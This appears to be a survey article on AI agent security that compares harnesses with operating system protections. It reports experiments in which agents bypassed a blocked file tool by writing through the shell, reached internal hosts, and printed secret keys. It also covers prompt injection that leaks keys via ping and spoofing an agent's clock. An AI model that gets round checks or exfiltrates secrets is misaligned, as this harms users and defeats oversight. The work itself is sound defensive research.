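- A system call has a precise contract. A tool has a description in ordinary language, and the wording can change how the model uses the tool (mutated).
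- A kernel validates the arguments of each call. Harnesses mostly leave the model's arguments unchecked (missing).
- Linux can filter which system calls a process may make. Agents have permission rules for tool calls, but a different command with the same effect can get past them (degraded).
- A kernel can produce a full trace of a program's calls. Agents keep partial logs that are not tamper-proof (degraded).

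Tool calls therefore resemble system calls as an interface, but much less as a boundary. The same pattern holds across the whole list. Of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms, seven provide functions and four provide protection: separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes and hooks (which let ordinary code intercept a tool call). All four protections act at the boundary between the agent and its host. Li and colleagues found almost nothing that protects one part of an agent from another. They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because users of a degraded system have reason to think it is protected.

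The headline figure, 56% missing, is a poor measure of how insecure agents are because it gives a debugger the same weight as a privilege ring. Five of the 65 missing entries only refer to another entry in the list. For example, control groups, which Linux uses to limit the resources of a set of processes, appear under both isolation and resource accounting. Some gaps also matter less in a well-configured deployment. For example, a memory limit on a container limits the agent inside it, although it cannot divide the memory fairly among the agent's tasks.

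Most of the verdicts also rest on argument rather than observation. Li and colleagues assigned 84 of them only by analysing documentation and design. Ten rest on published measurements, attacks or documentation, and 25 on the team's own experiments, with three mechanisms counted in both the ten and the 25.

### Separating the harness from the model

When an agent does not do something forbidden, either the harness blocked the action or the model never attempted it. Only the block is a protection in the operating system sense, so the experiments had to tell the two apart.

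Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In a *scripted* run, a script replaces the model and issues a fixed series of tool calls, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In a *real-model* run, a model receives a task and chooses its own tool calls, which shows whether the action happens in practice. The researchers ran each real-model test five times, all with gpt-6.1-sol.

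Every run began in a fresh container with no internet access. The researchers tested three of the products' permission modes: the default, one for file edits, and a bypass mode that turns most checks off. They judged each result by inspecting the container afterwards, because the tools' reports were unreliable. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. They counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action. In an early version of one experiment, two agents left no downloaded data behind, but only because the download had failed.

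### File and network checks

The file experiment tested writing a harmless marker file outside the workspace, the folder where the agent works. In scripted runs in bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even when the path was indirect. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed it. In all three products, the shell tool, which runs arbitrary system commands, then wrote to the same place.

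This is not very damning for Claude Code and Codex CLI, since bypass mode is supposed to remove the checks. Gemini CLI is more informative because it left one check on, which covered only the file tool. With a real model in control, the file ended up outside the workspace in all five runs. In four of them, the model first tried the file tool, was refused, and then wrote the file through the shell. It did so to complete its task, and no attacker was needed.

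On an ordinary computer, the kernel checks a file's permissions whether the request comes from a text editor, a copy command or a script. Gemini CLI's check was more like one built into a text editor, which stops the editor from saving to a folder while every other program can still write there.

Li and colleagues conclude that the three products enforce boundaries in individual tools and not on the process as a whole. Their results support this for bypass mode, but not in general. In its default and edits modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox, which applies to the whole process. This is the mechanism that comes most directly from operating systems, and it worked as it does there. Claude Code asks the user for approval in those modes, and that worked too.

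The network experiment tested whether each product could fetch a page from an internal host, a machine on a private network. Such machines often accept any request from inside the network, and cloud providers run internal services that can supply credentials. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in tools for fetching web pages, and both check the address. Codex CLI has no built-in fetching tool. In scripted runs, a shell command reached the internal host in all three products.

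The runs with a real model gave very different results. Codex CLI's agent reached the host in five runs out of five and Gemini CLI's in one, while Claude Code's agent never tried. The scripted run shows that Claude Code does not protect internal hosts, though these runs alone could suggest that it does. All three products used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their system prompts and the tools they offer, but Li and colleagues did not test which of these matters. They suggest applying the network policy to the process, as operating systems usually do, so that it covers the shell as well.

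A model's habits can also hide a missing safeguard. If somebody edits a file after an agent has read it, the agent may overwrite the edit. Only Claude Code's own write tool checks for this, and in scripted runs a shell command destroyed the edit in every product. In all 99 valid real-model runs, the edit survived because the model either reread the file before writing or only added to it, but a different model might overwrite it.

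### What else the list turned up

The clock is the best example of a gap that a list of attacks would miss. Li and colleagues found that existing classifications of attacks on agents had no category for time. Time came up only because every operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set. Agents have no equivalent and get the date as text in a prompt or a tool's output. Anyone who controls that text might make an expired certificate look valid, or get an agent to release software before a freeze ends.

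The researchers tested this and found the danger narrower than the documentation suggested. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the model checked the machine's clock, but the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. Li and colleagues do not rank this among the most urgent problems, but an agent without a shell would have no other clock to check.

Some of the other findings also apply to ordinary operating systems. A sub-agent, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs. On Unix, too, a child process normally inherits its parent's rights. Li and colleagues also found that in all three products one process could read another's environment variables, which often hold secret keys. Linux allows this by default between processes of the same user. When the researchers asked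 a real model to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. In both the inheritance of rights and the access to environment variables, the products behave like the operating system, including defaults that suit a user's own trusted programs better than an agent that reads strangers' web pages.

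Other experiments covered stopping tasks, model-based permission monitors, and the notes, settings and transcripts that agents can write. Altogether, 16 of the 25 tested mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted, seven results made the description more precise, and two verdicts changed from missing to degraded. If the 84 untested verdicts were wrong at the same rate, about seven would change and half of the 116 mechanisms would still be rated missing. That extrapolation is weak because the researchers chose the tests to settle doubtful cases rather than at random.

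Five runs also leave a lot of room for chance. When a behaviour appears in all $n$ of $n$ runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for proportions) is $n/(n+1.96^2)$. For five runs this is 0.57, so a behaviour seen in all five could occur little more than half the time. Raising the lower end to 0.95 would take 73 runs, all showing the behaviour. Scripted runs do not have this problem because they are deterministic. Testing with a single model is another limit, since Anthropic and Google build their products around their own models and their customers may see different behaviour. All the results come from particular versions of the products, running without their interactive interfaces.

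### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues study assistants like OpenClaw, which connect to a person's files, email and messaging accounts and can install add-ons called skills. People had catalogued more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw within about five months of its release. The researchers leave out coding agents on the grounds that their makers control them more tightly.

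The researchers chose the most popular project in each of four categories. OpenClaw aims for broad functionality. IronClaw is a version rewritten for security, and Nanobot's main loop is under 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, leaves OpenClaw unchanged but runs it inside a container with filters around it.

Each assistant ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test. The attacker knew the source code but had no direct access to the machine, and could only send messages to the assistant or supply a skill. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the attack reached its goal, so the result did not depend on what the assistant reported. Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Each of the 16 scenarios tested a protection that operating systems have:

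| Protection | What the attacks tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface to the machine | Run commands or new code without approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Process isolation | Reach another user's or another skill's data | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | Reach credentials or the agent's own code and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
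| Network filtering | Contact people or addresses that should be off limits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | Alter or evade the record | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Successful attacks** | | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

The totals leave out attacks that did not apply. IronClaw's number is low partly because it has fewer features, which made four attacks impossible to attempt.

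The sandboxing row is the comparison's clearest success. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on it worked. Against the three sandboxed assistants, 2 of 15 attacks worked. The sandboxes stopped every attempt to change the agent's program code, read its environment variables or collect credentials from the user's home folder. The two attacks that worked relied on small mistakes that let them change IronClaw's configuration and read NemoClaw's system prompt. Nanobot blocked all five attacks, but its sandbox is off by default, and the researchers turned it on because the documentation recommends it.

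The same sandboxes did little for process isolation, where 11 of 13 attacks on the three sandboxed assistants still worked. A sandbox separates the assistant from the rest of the computer, but two people who use the same assistant are both inside the sandbox. An operating system would run their programs as separate processes with separate memory. None of the four assistants has this separation, and tools that run one after another share a single context. NemoClaw, which confines the whole assistant, is the clearest example. It stopped four of the five sandboxing attacks, but all five isolation attacks worked on the unmodified OpenClaw inside it. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their list, where sandboxing an agent changes none of the verdicts about its interior.

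Attackers could get another user's data from all four assistants and make them message people they had no reason to contact. Pirch and colleagues note that these assistants are built mainly to reply to whoever wrote to them. A rule limiting them to replies would be easy to state and enforce, even though it is hard to keep an assistant whose job is sending messages from sending harmful ones. Nobody had added such a rule, which supports the view that agents' makers have borrowed too little from operating systems.

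The main result, in which all 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw, probably overstates how easily the same attacks would work against someone who runs it with a stronger model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open model that mostly complied with the attacks. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5 without adapting them, only five worked against OpenClaw. IronClaw's total fell from seven to six, so with GPT-5.5 the count no longer favours IronClaw, the assistant designed for security. Pirch and colleagues think that better-crafted attacks would probably have got further, but they stopped there to save money. Their main result is best read, like one of Li and colleagues' scripted runs, as showing what the harness stops when the model stops nothing.

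### Where the check runs

Li and colleagues judge that rules in the prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements. They rate seven kinds of defence outside the model, from hooks to host sandboxes, as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, but only for the routes each defence covers. That is a large qualification, because in the file experiment Gemini CLI's path check was ordinary code outside the model, and the model got round it by using another tool.

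*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raises the related problem that an agent may be able to alter or bypass a check even when the check runs outside the model. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit evaluates a policy before each tool call, but its policy engine runs in the same process as the agent, so other code in that process could change the policy or skip the check. Microsoft accordingly promises "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". *AgentKernel* makes a similar criticism of AIOS, the early agent kernel. Agents that run inside the AIOS server share its memory and can avoid its system calls altogether, and its permission manager is only a stub. This supports Ke's objection that such "processes" are isolated by convention.

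The AgentKernel design moves the check out of the agent's reach. An agent has only three connections to the outside, one each for the model, tools and storage, and all of them pass through a separate security kernel. Before a tool starts, the security kernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use. It then installs this list in the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small checking programs inside that kernel. Every process the tool starts inherits the same limits, and the system pauses any process that exceeds them. In the file experiment, this design would have applied the same limit to a shell command as to the file tool.

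The permissions themselves are an intersection:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

Here $S_{\text{dev}}$ is what the developer allows, $S_{\text{ops}}$ what the operator allows and $S_{\text{ctx}}$ what the security kernel allows in the current context. All three must allow an action, so one carelessly written policy cannot override the others. A sub-agent can receive only rights its parent already has.

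Zou and colleagues apply the same rule when several skills work together, which looks too strict. In the weather errand, one skill needs the network and no files, while the other needs a file and no network. The intersection of their permissions is empty, so applying the rule literally would stop the whole task. The design also includes a separate list for each tool, which would avoid this problem, but Zou and colleagues do not explain how the two rules fit together.

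Nobody has yet shown how well AgentKernel works. Zou and colleagues report no measurements and list both its speed and its resistance to attack as open questions. They also concede that its trusted computing base is large. It includes a remote identity registry and two language-model classifiers, so it falls far short of Anderson's requirement that it be small. The guarantee also holds only if every route passes through the three connections. It fails if an agent keeps an old password or direct access to a disk, and the design leaves it to whoever deploys the system to prevent this.

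The closest thing to a measurement comes from systems that already place a check around the whole agent. Codex CLI's kernel sandbox held in the file experiment. NemoClaw, whose network filter covers everything in its container, was the only one of the four assistants to stop the attack that fetched an arbitrary web address. IronClaw also has a list of permitted addresses, but the list applies to its sandboxed tools, and the attack succeeded. There are only a few cases, but they all favour checks around the whole agent over checks in individual tools.

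## What checking individual actions cannot decide

Even if a check covers the whole agent, and the agent cannot bypass or alter it, the check observes only one run of the agent up to the present step. That is too little evidence to determine whether the agent is following some of the rules people want it to follow, however well engineers build the check.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the Cornell computer scientist Fred B. Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by following a program's steps and stopping the program when its next step would break the rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating system protections work this way.

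Such a monitor observes a single run, so its verdict cannot depend on what the program does in other runs. It has no knowledge of the future either, so it cannot let a program do something forbidden in the hope that a later step will put things right. And if it rejects a run at all, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable under these limits is a *safety property*, a rule that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, if $P$ is the set of acceptable runs, then for every run $\sigma$

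$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. Every unacceptable run has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable, and the monitor must stop the program before that point.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the answer may still come. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

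A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because halting a program does not stop time from passing.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the result to agents, whose actions are often irreversible. A gate that allows or blocks each tool call cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate cannot retract a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have sent the confirmation. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate must allow or block each call before the next one.

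Completing the user's task is a liveness property, so no monitor can guarantee it. The user also wants the agent to do nothing else, and a monitor might be able to enforce that.

### Reading a secret, then sending

One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. With a secret in place of the file, the monitor needs only two states:

```
start --> ( not read ) ---- read secret ----> ( read )
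            |      ^                          |    ^
            +------+                          +----+
     anything but "read secret"         anything but "send"
```

The monitor allows any step that has an arrow from the current state. The right-hand state has no outgoing arrow for "send", so a program that tries to send from there has to stop.

Enforcing this rule takes one bit of memory, but also a complete definition of "send". Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code asked for approval before many network commands but not before `ping`. Instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up the address would then send the keys to the attacker.

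The rule also blocks many harmless actions, because much of an assistant's work consists of reading something private and then sending something. For example, an agent that reads a password to log in to a weather service can no longer tell its user that the forecast is ready.

The user really wants the agent not to leak the secret, and that is a different kind of rule. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then writes to a colleague, "Let's meet at three." The message is harmless if the agent would have proposed three o'clock whatever the file contained. If it would have proposed four for a lower salary, and the colleague knows this, the same message reveals something about the salary. The run is identical in both cases, so inspecting it cannot show whether the message leaked anything.

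Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of such rules. An ordinary property sorts individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a *hyperproperty* sorts whole systems, each one a set of possible runs. The best-known example is noninterference, which in a simple form requires of a system $S$ that

$$\forall t,t' \in S:\quad \mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}(t)=\mathrm{out}(t')$$

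Two runs with the same public inputs ("low") must produce the same public outputs, whatever the secrets were.

Forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. It never breaks the noninterference rule above either, because any two remaining runs still agree. But it can break some other hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. If a stricter policy allows only the runs that output the secret bit, the system always reveals it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts it as an advantage that policies can be tightened step by step, but that advantage does not extend to every rule about secrets. Blocking a message also replaces a run with a shorter one rather than just removing it. A monitor that blocks a message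 only when the secret has a certain value can therefore leak that value to anyone who notices the message is missing.

Leaks can still be prevented. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent them enforce a stricter safety property, as the two-state monitor does. The practical question is how much useful work the stricter rule blocks.

### Permitted steps, forbidden results

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which every action passes its check but the run as a whole violates what the user authorised. A monitor can prevent some of these violations. In one experiment, an agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B worked with a calendar. Each disclosure it could make was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had consented to share. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, and still did so in 20 of 60 when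 a guard compared each action with the declared purpose. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A limit on total disclosure is a safety property, and the monitor could enforce it once it kept track of earlier disclosures.

Their main example is out of reach. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and authorises it to share when the user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the assistant offers ten o'clock when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and eleven when it is a confidential job interview. Both are free slots. Pandey and colleagues write the rule as

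$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

for every pair of runs. $D$ picks out the part of the private information that the purpose covers (free or busy), and $\alpha$ the part of the message that matters (which slots the assistant offers). If two runs agree on everything the assistant may use, they must agree on what it discloses.

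They prove that a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. Any run agrees with itself, so a system that could produce only that run would comply. A monitor that never flags a compliant system must therefore pass every run.

The theorem depends heavily on the word "never". Real monitors raise false alarms all the time, and one that blocked every message after the assistant had read the reasons would catch the leak. The theorem shows that catching such leaks requires accepting some false alarms, which could be few or many.

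Nine language models also judged the example one action at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times, about as often as it blocked a harmless control. This was almost inevitable because a single run contains no evidence of the leak. The results were more informative when the models could compare both runs. Eight of the nine then flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

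Comparing runs means running the agent again with a different secret, and because models are partly random, any finite number of runs gives only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues mention an easier remedy, which is to produce the message from the free/busy view alone. If the assistant never receives the reasons, its message cannot depend on them. This is least privilege, and it works here because the task doesn't need the reasons. Not all models exploit such gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak in 80 test episodes, but no monitor could have certified that behaviour from one run.

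"Pursue the user's aim and no other" is harder still to check. An agent told to free disk space might delete some old log files. It makes the same tool call whether it is following the order or removing traces of an earlier mistake, so no test of the call alone can distinguish the two. They differ in what the agent would have done if the disk had been half empty, or if the logs had recorded nothing awkward. Operating systems have never checked what a program would do in other circumstances, but someone could at least read an ordinary script in advance to find out.

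*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to check intent anyway. Its agents make no general system calls. Before starting, an agent submits a manifest of its inputs, outputs, network addresses and the points where a human must confirm, and the system creates interfaces only for what the manifest lists. This would prevent many dangerous combinations, such as reading an internal document and then opening an arbitrary connection. But the system checks a declaration in a fixed format rather than the intent itself, and the design assumes that manifests come from a trusted source, so somebody still has to turn what the user wants into a correct manifest.

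### Issue 745

A very small request shows how hard that is. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a site where programmers share code and track problems, which it calls issues.) A phone app's developer decides what the app is for and lists the permissions it needs, but the agent has only this sentence, so its policy cannot exist before the user types it. The paper derives a least-privilege policy under which the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

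It is hard for a monitor to enforce this by checking the agent's clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about clicks at certain screen positions stops working once the page layout changes. This is the *semantic gap*, the difference between the terms people use to state a policy and the events a monitor can observe. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the messages between the browser and the website. To post the comment, the browser has to send GitLab a request that identifies the issue, however the agent clicks.

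Some of the gap remains even there. GitLab accepts commands inside comments, so an agent with permission to comment on an issue can also close it by including the line `/close`, even though the policy never mentioned closing issues. An engineer could block such commands. But in some teams "comment that we're done" might well mean that the issue should be closed, and the wording alone doesn't show whether it does.

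Then the user asks the agent to "summarize issue 745 for me". For this task, the agent must read the whole discussion, which may include comments by strangers, but it doesn't need to write anything. If the system adds the new permissions to the old ones, the agent reads strangers' text while it can still post in the user's name. Replacing the old permissions is better, but the component that works out the new policy may use a context that already contains untrusted text. Clearing the context first is secure, but it also erases what the agent has learned so far.

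Issue 745 may also depend on another issue. A helpful agent would summarise both, but a policy for issue 745 forbids that. If the policy let the agent follow any reference it finds, a stranger could direct the agent by writing a reference.

### From a request to a formal policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the successor to that paper, states what a correct translation would be. Let $N$ be the request in natural language and $P$ the formal policy. For every state $s$ that the system can reach and every action $a$,

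$$P \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s \iff N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s$$

A computer can evaluate the left side, but the right side requires somebody to decide what the request means in each of a vast number of situations, most of which the user never thought about. The paper concedes that any automatic check of this condition is probabilistic, and that existing translators usually rely on unvalidated model output.

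Part of the difficulty is that a monitor cannot enforce "Do not share sensitive data" until someone has listed what counts as sensitive. One of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the recipient against the list is easy, but deciding whether the text contains personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, and no combination of rules using the same information can improve on it.

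The paper suggests restricting the language of requests and policies so they can be compared more reliably. It also calls for translators with a bound on how far the policy can differ from the request. Nobody has either for requests in general. Translating requests into policies is still worth attempting, because a model can write the policy before any untrusted text arrives, and a person can read the result. A model that judges each action during the run has neither advantage.

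### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is the main fix researchers have tried. It labels each piece of data, passes the label on to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks labels before each consequential tool call, without assessing the purpose of the action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

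$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$, called the *join*, stands for the strictest label that the combination requires. One policy permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email in the context makes every later decision untrusted. The designs that avoid this build on Willison's idea of splitting the agent between two models. One model plans and never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

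In CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter keeps a tag with every value, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises as a pair: the sources that influenced the value and the components that may read it. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) stresses, the interpreter sets these tags, not the model, so injected text cannot get a better tag through persuasive wording. The drawback, according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

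FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop. If a user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. The emails come back with the label "untrusted".
2. FIDES stores them in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted.
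3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, also untrusted.
4. The planning model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. The policy requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but lets the message itself be untrusted, so the call goes through.

A malicious email can still spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty, but it cannot change the recipient or add a tool call.

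Some tasks depend on the content, such as "if one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For these, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. A policy may then accept it, because an attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can cause or prevent a calendar entry but cannot dictate new instructions. The planning model can also read a whole variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and later checks are stricter.

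### The cost in completed tasks

Most of these systems have reported results on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4o. The middle columns show the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
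|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, labels and checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raises it to 50%. The zeros come from Costa and colleagues' own review of the results. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but they excluded these for reasons such as the policy having permitted the action.

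Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. Better models do this less. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Other tasks fail because the policy works as intended, and a better model cannot make them comply with it. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

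Kolluri and colleagues, from the same Microsoft group, argue that the comparison is unfair to the checks, because careful users make an undefended agent ask before each consequential action. They consider it fairer to measure how many tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone. On the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24% and FIDES 50%. Their new agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, finished 59%. On o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37) but finished slightly fewer tasks.

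Part of the reduction in approvals comes from *endorsement*, in which a person declares a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a careless endorsement also marks everything else in the email as trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a label check can replace human review meant to catch attacks, but not review meant to catch the model's own mistakes.

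*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a larger gain from a newer design, which lets a sub-agent that has read untrusted data keep using tools within the limits set by its labels. With policies on, it completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies off, so this test can show how much the policies reduce task completion but not how much protection they add.

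### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a tracker can often follow the data. If a line of code computes $z = x + 1$, then $z$ depends on $x$ and needs no label from $y$. A tracker can't follow data through a language model this way, because any part of the input might influence any part of the output. The only label certain to be strict enough is therefore the join of the labels on everything in the context.

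These restrictions accumulate quickly. An agent that has combined the two documents above may send its output only to B and C. If it then reads a third document that only A and D may read, nobody may receive anything it writes, even text unrelated to the documents. Researchers call this *label creep*. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of an agent that uses private notes to draft a reply to an email. The reply inherits the label "private", so the monitor always refuses it, even if it reveals nothing from the notes.

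Changing how agents communicate and which of them hold sensitive tools reduces the spread of labels a little. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks without using a language model. Each task had 4 to 20 tool calls divided among several agents. Labels spread less when agents could talk to one another directly, because no intermediary picked up the labels of messages it only passed on. When four calls in a 20-call task returned sensitive data, the share of calls with the strict label was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than in the ideal arrangement. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. But labels still spread in the ideal arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will need ways to remove them.

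The alternative is to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) does this and removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It blocked all 34 attack calls, which is encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. Because estimated labels are only probably right, the guarantee that made the approach attractive also becomes only probable.

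Conservative tracking also misses some flows. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared its own tracker with a FIDES-style tracker. The FIDES-style tracker raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where no data had flowed, and it missed 23 of 40 cases where data influenced *which* action the agent took without appearing in the action itself.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that second weakness. FIDES guarantees what they call explicit secrecy, which covers data that an agent copies or transforms into a message. If an agent searches the public web only when a confidential email mentions a merger, the search reveals the merger even though its text contains nothing secret. (The guarantee also excludes timing and other covert channels.) To close the gap, they write, the system would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential. It would then block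 the same harmless messages as the two-state monitor.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia also assume that the planning model is trustworthy, and they defend it against untrusted text. In Kolluri and colleagues' policies, a message may go out if either the decision to send it arose in a trusted context or every recipient may read the contents. A planning model that had read no untrusted text, and decided on its own to send a confidential file to a stranger, would meet the first condition. Requiring both conditions would stop that message, but it would also stop every message in which the user wanted to share such a file with someone new.

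## Privilege rings and the ranking of instructions

CaMeL and FIDES use ordinary code to record the source of each piece of text. Many agents rely on the model to track this, and developers train the model to prioritize instructions from some sources over those from others. Engineers often compare this order of priority to privilege rings. Both have a few levels with the most trusted at the top, but privilege rings are enforced by a processor, while the order of priority is applied by the model itself.

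### How a processor enforces a ring

*A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes the rings of Multics, a system used at the same time by many people who had different goals and answered to different authorities. The first version of Multics enforced its rings partly in software, and the new design moved almost all of that work into the processor.

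Multics divides memory into segments. Each segment that a process can use has a descriptor, which holds flags for reading, writing and executing, and numbers that give the range of rings each permission covers. The processor keeps the current ring, from 0 to 7, in a register and compares it with the descriptor on every memory reference. If a segment allows writing only from rings 0 to 3 and a program in ring 4 tries to write there, the processor stops the instruction and transfers control to the supervisor, the core of the system. Schroeder and Saltzer wanted hardware to check every reference so that the protection would hold against "arbitrary machine language programs" that users might write.

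Rings also have to cope with a privileged program that works for a less privileged one. Suppose a program in ring 5 asks the supervisor to write a result to a certain address, and the address belongs to a segment that only the supervisor may change. The supervisor has the right to write there, so a check of the supervisor's own ring would pass. The processor therefore checks the write against an effective ring:

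$$r_{\text{eff}} = \max(r_{\text{current}},\ r_{\text{pointer}},\ r_{\text{stored}},\ w)$$

Here $r_{\text{current}}$ is the running ring and $r_{\text{pointer}}$ is a ring number passed along with the address. If the program found the address in memory, $r_{\text{stored}}$ is the ring number stored beside it, and $w$ is the highest-numbered ring that may write to that part of memory. The result is the least privileged ring that could have influenced the address. The write fails, as it would have if the ring 5 program had attempted it directly.

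The execute flag separates instructions from data. Multics could turn it off for a segment that held only data, and modern processors have a similar flag for each page of memory, often called the NX (no-execute) bit. An attacker who sends a program an overlong input may plant machine code in its memory, but the processor will not run code from a page whose NX bit is set.

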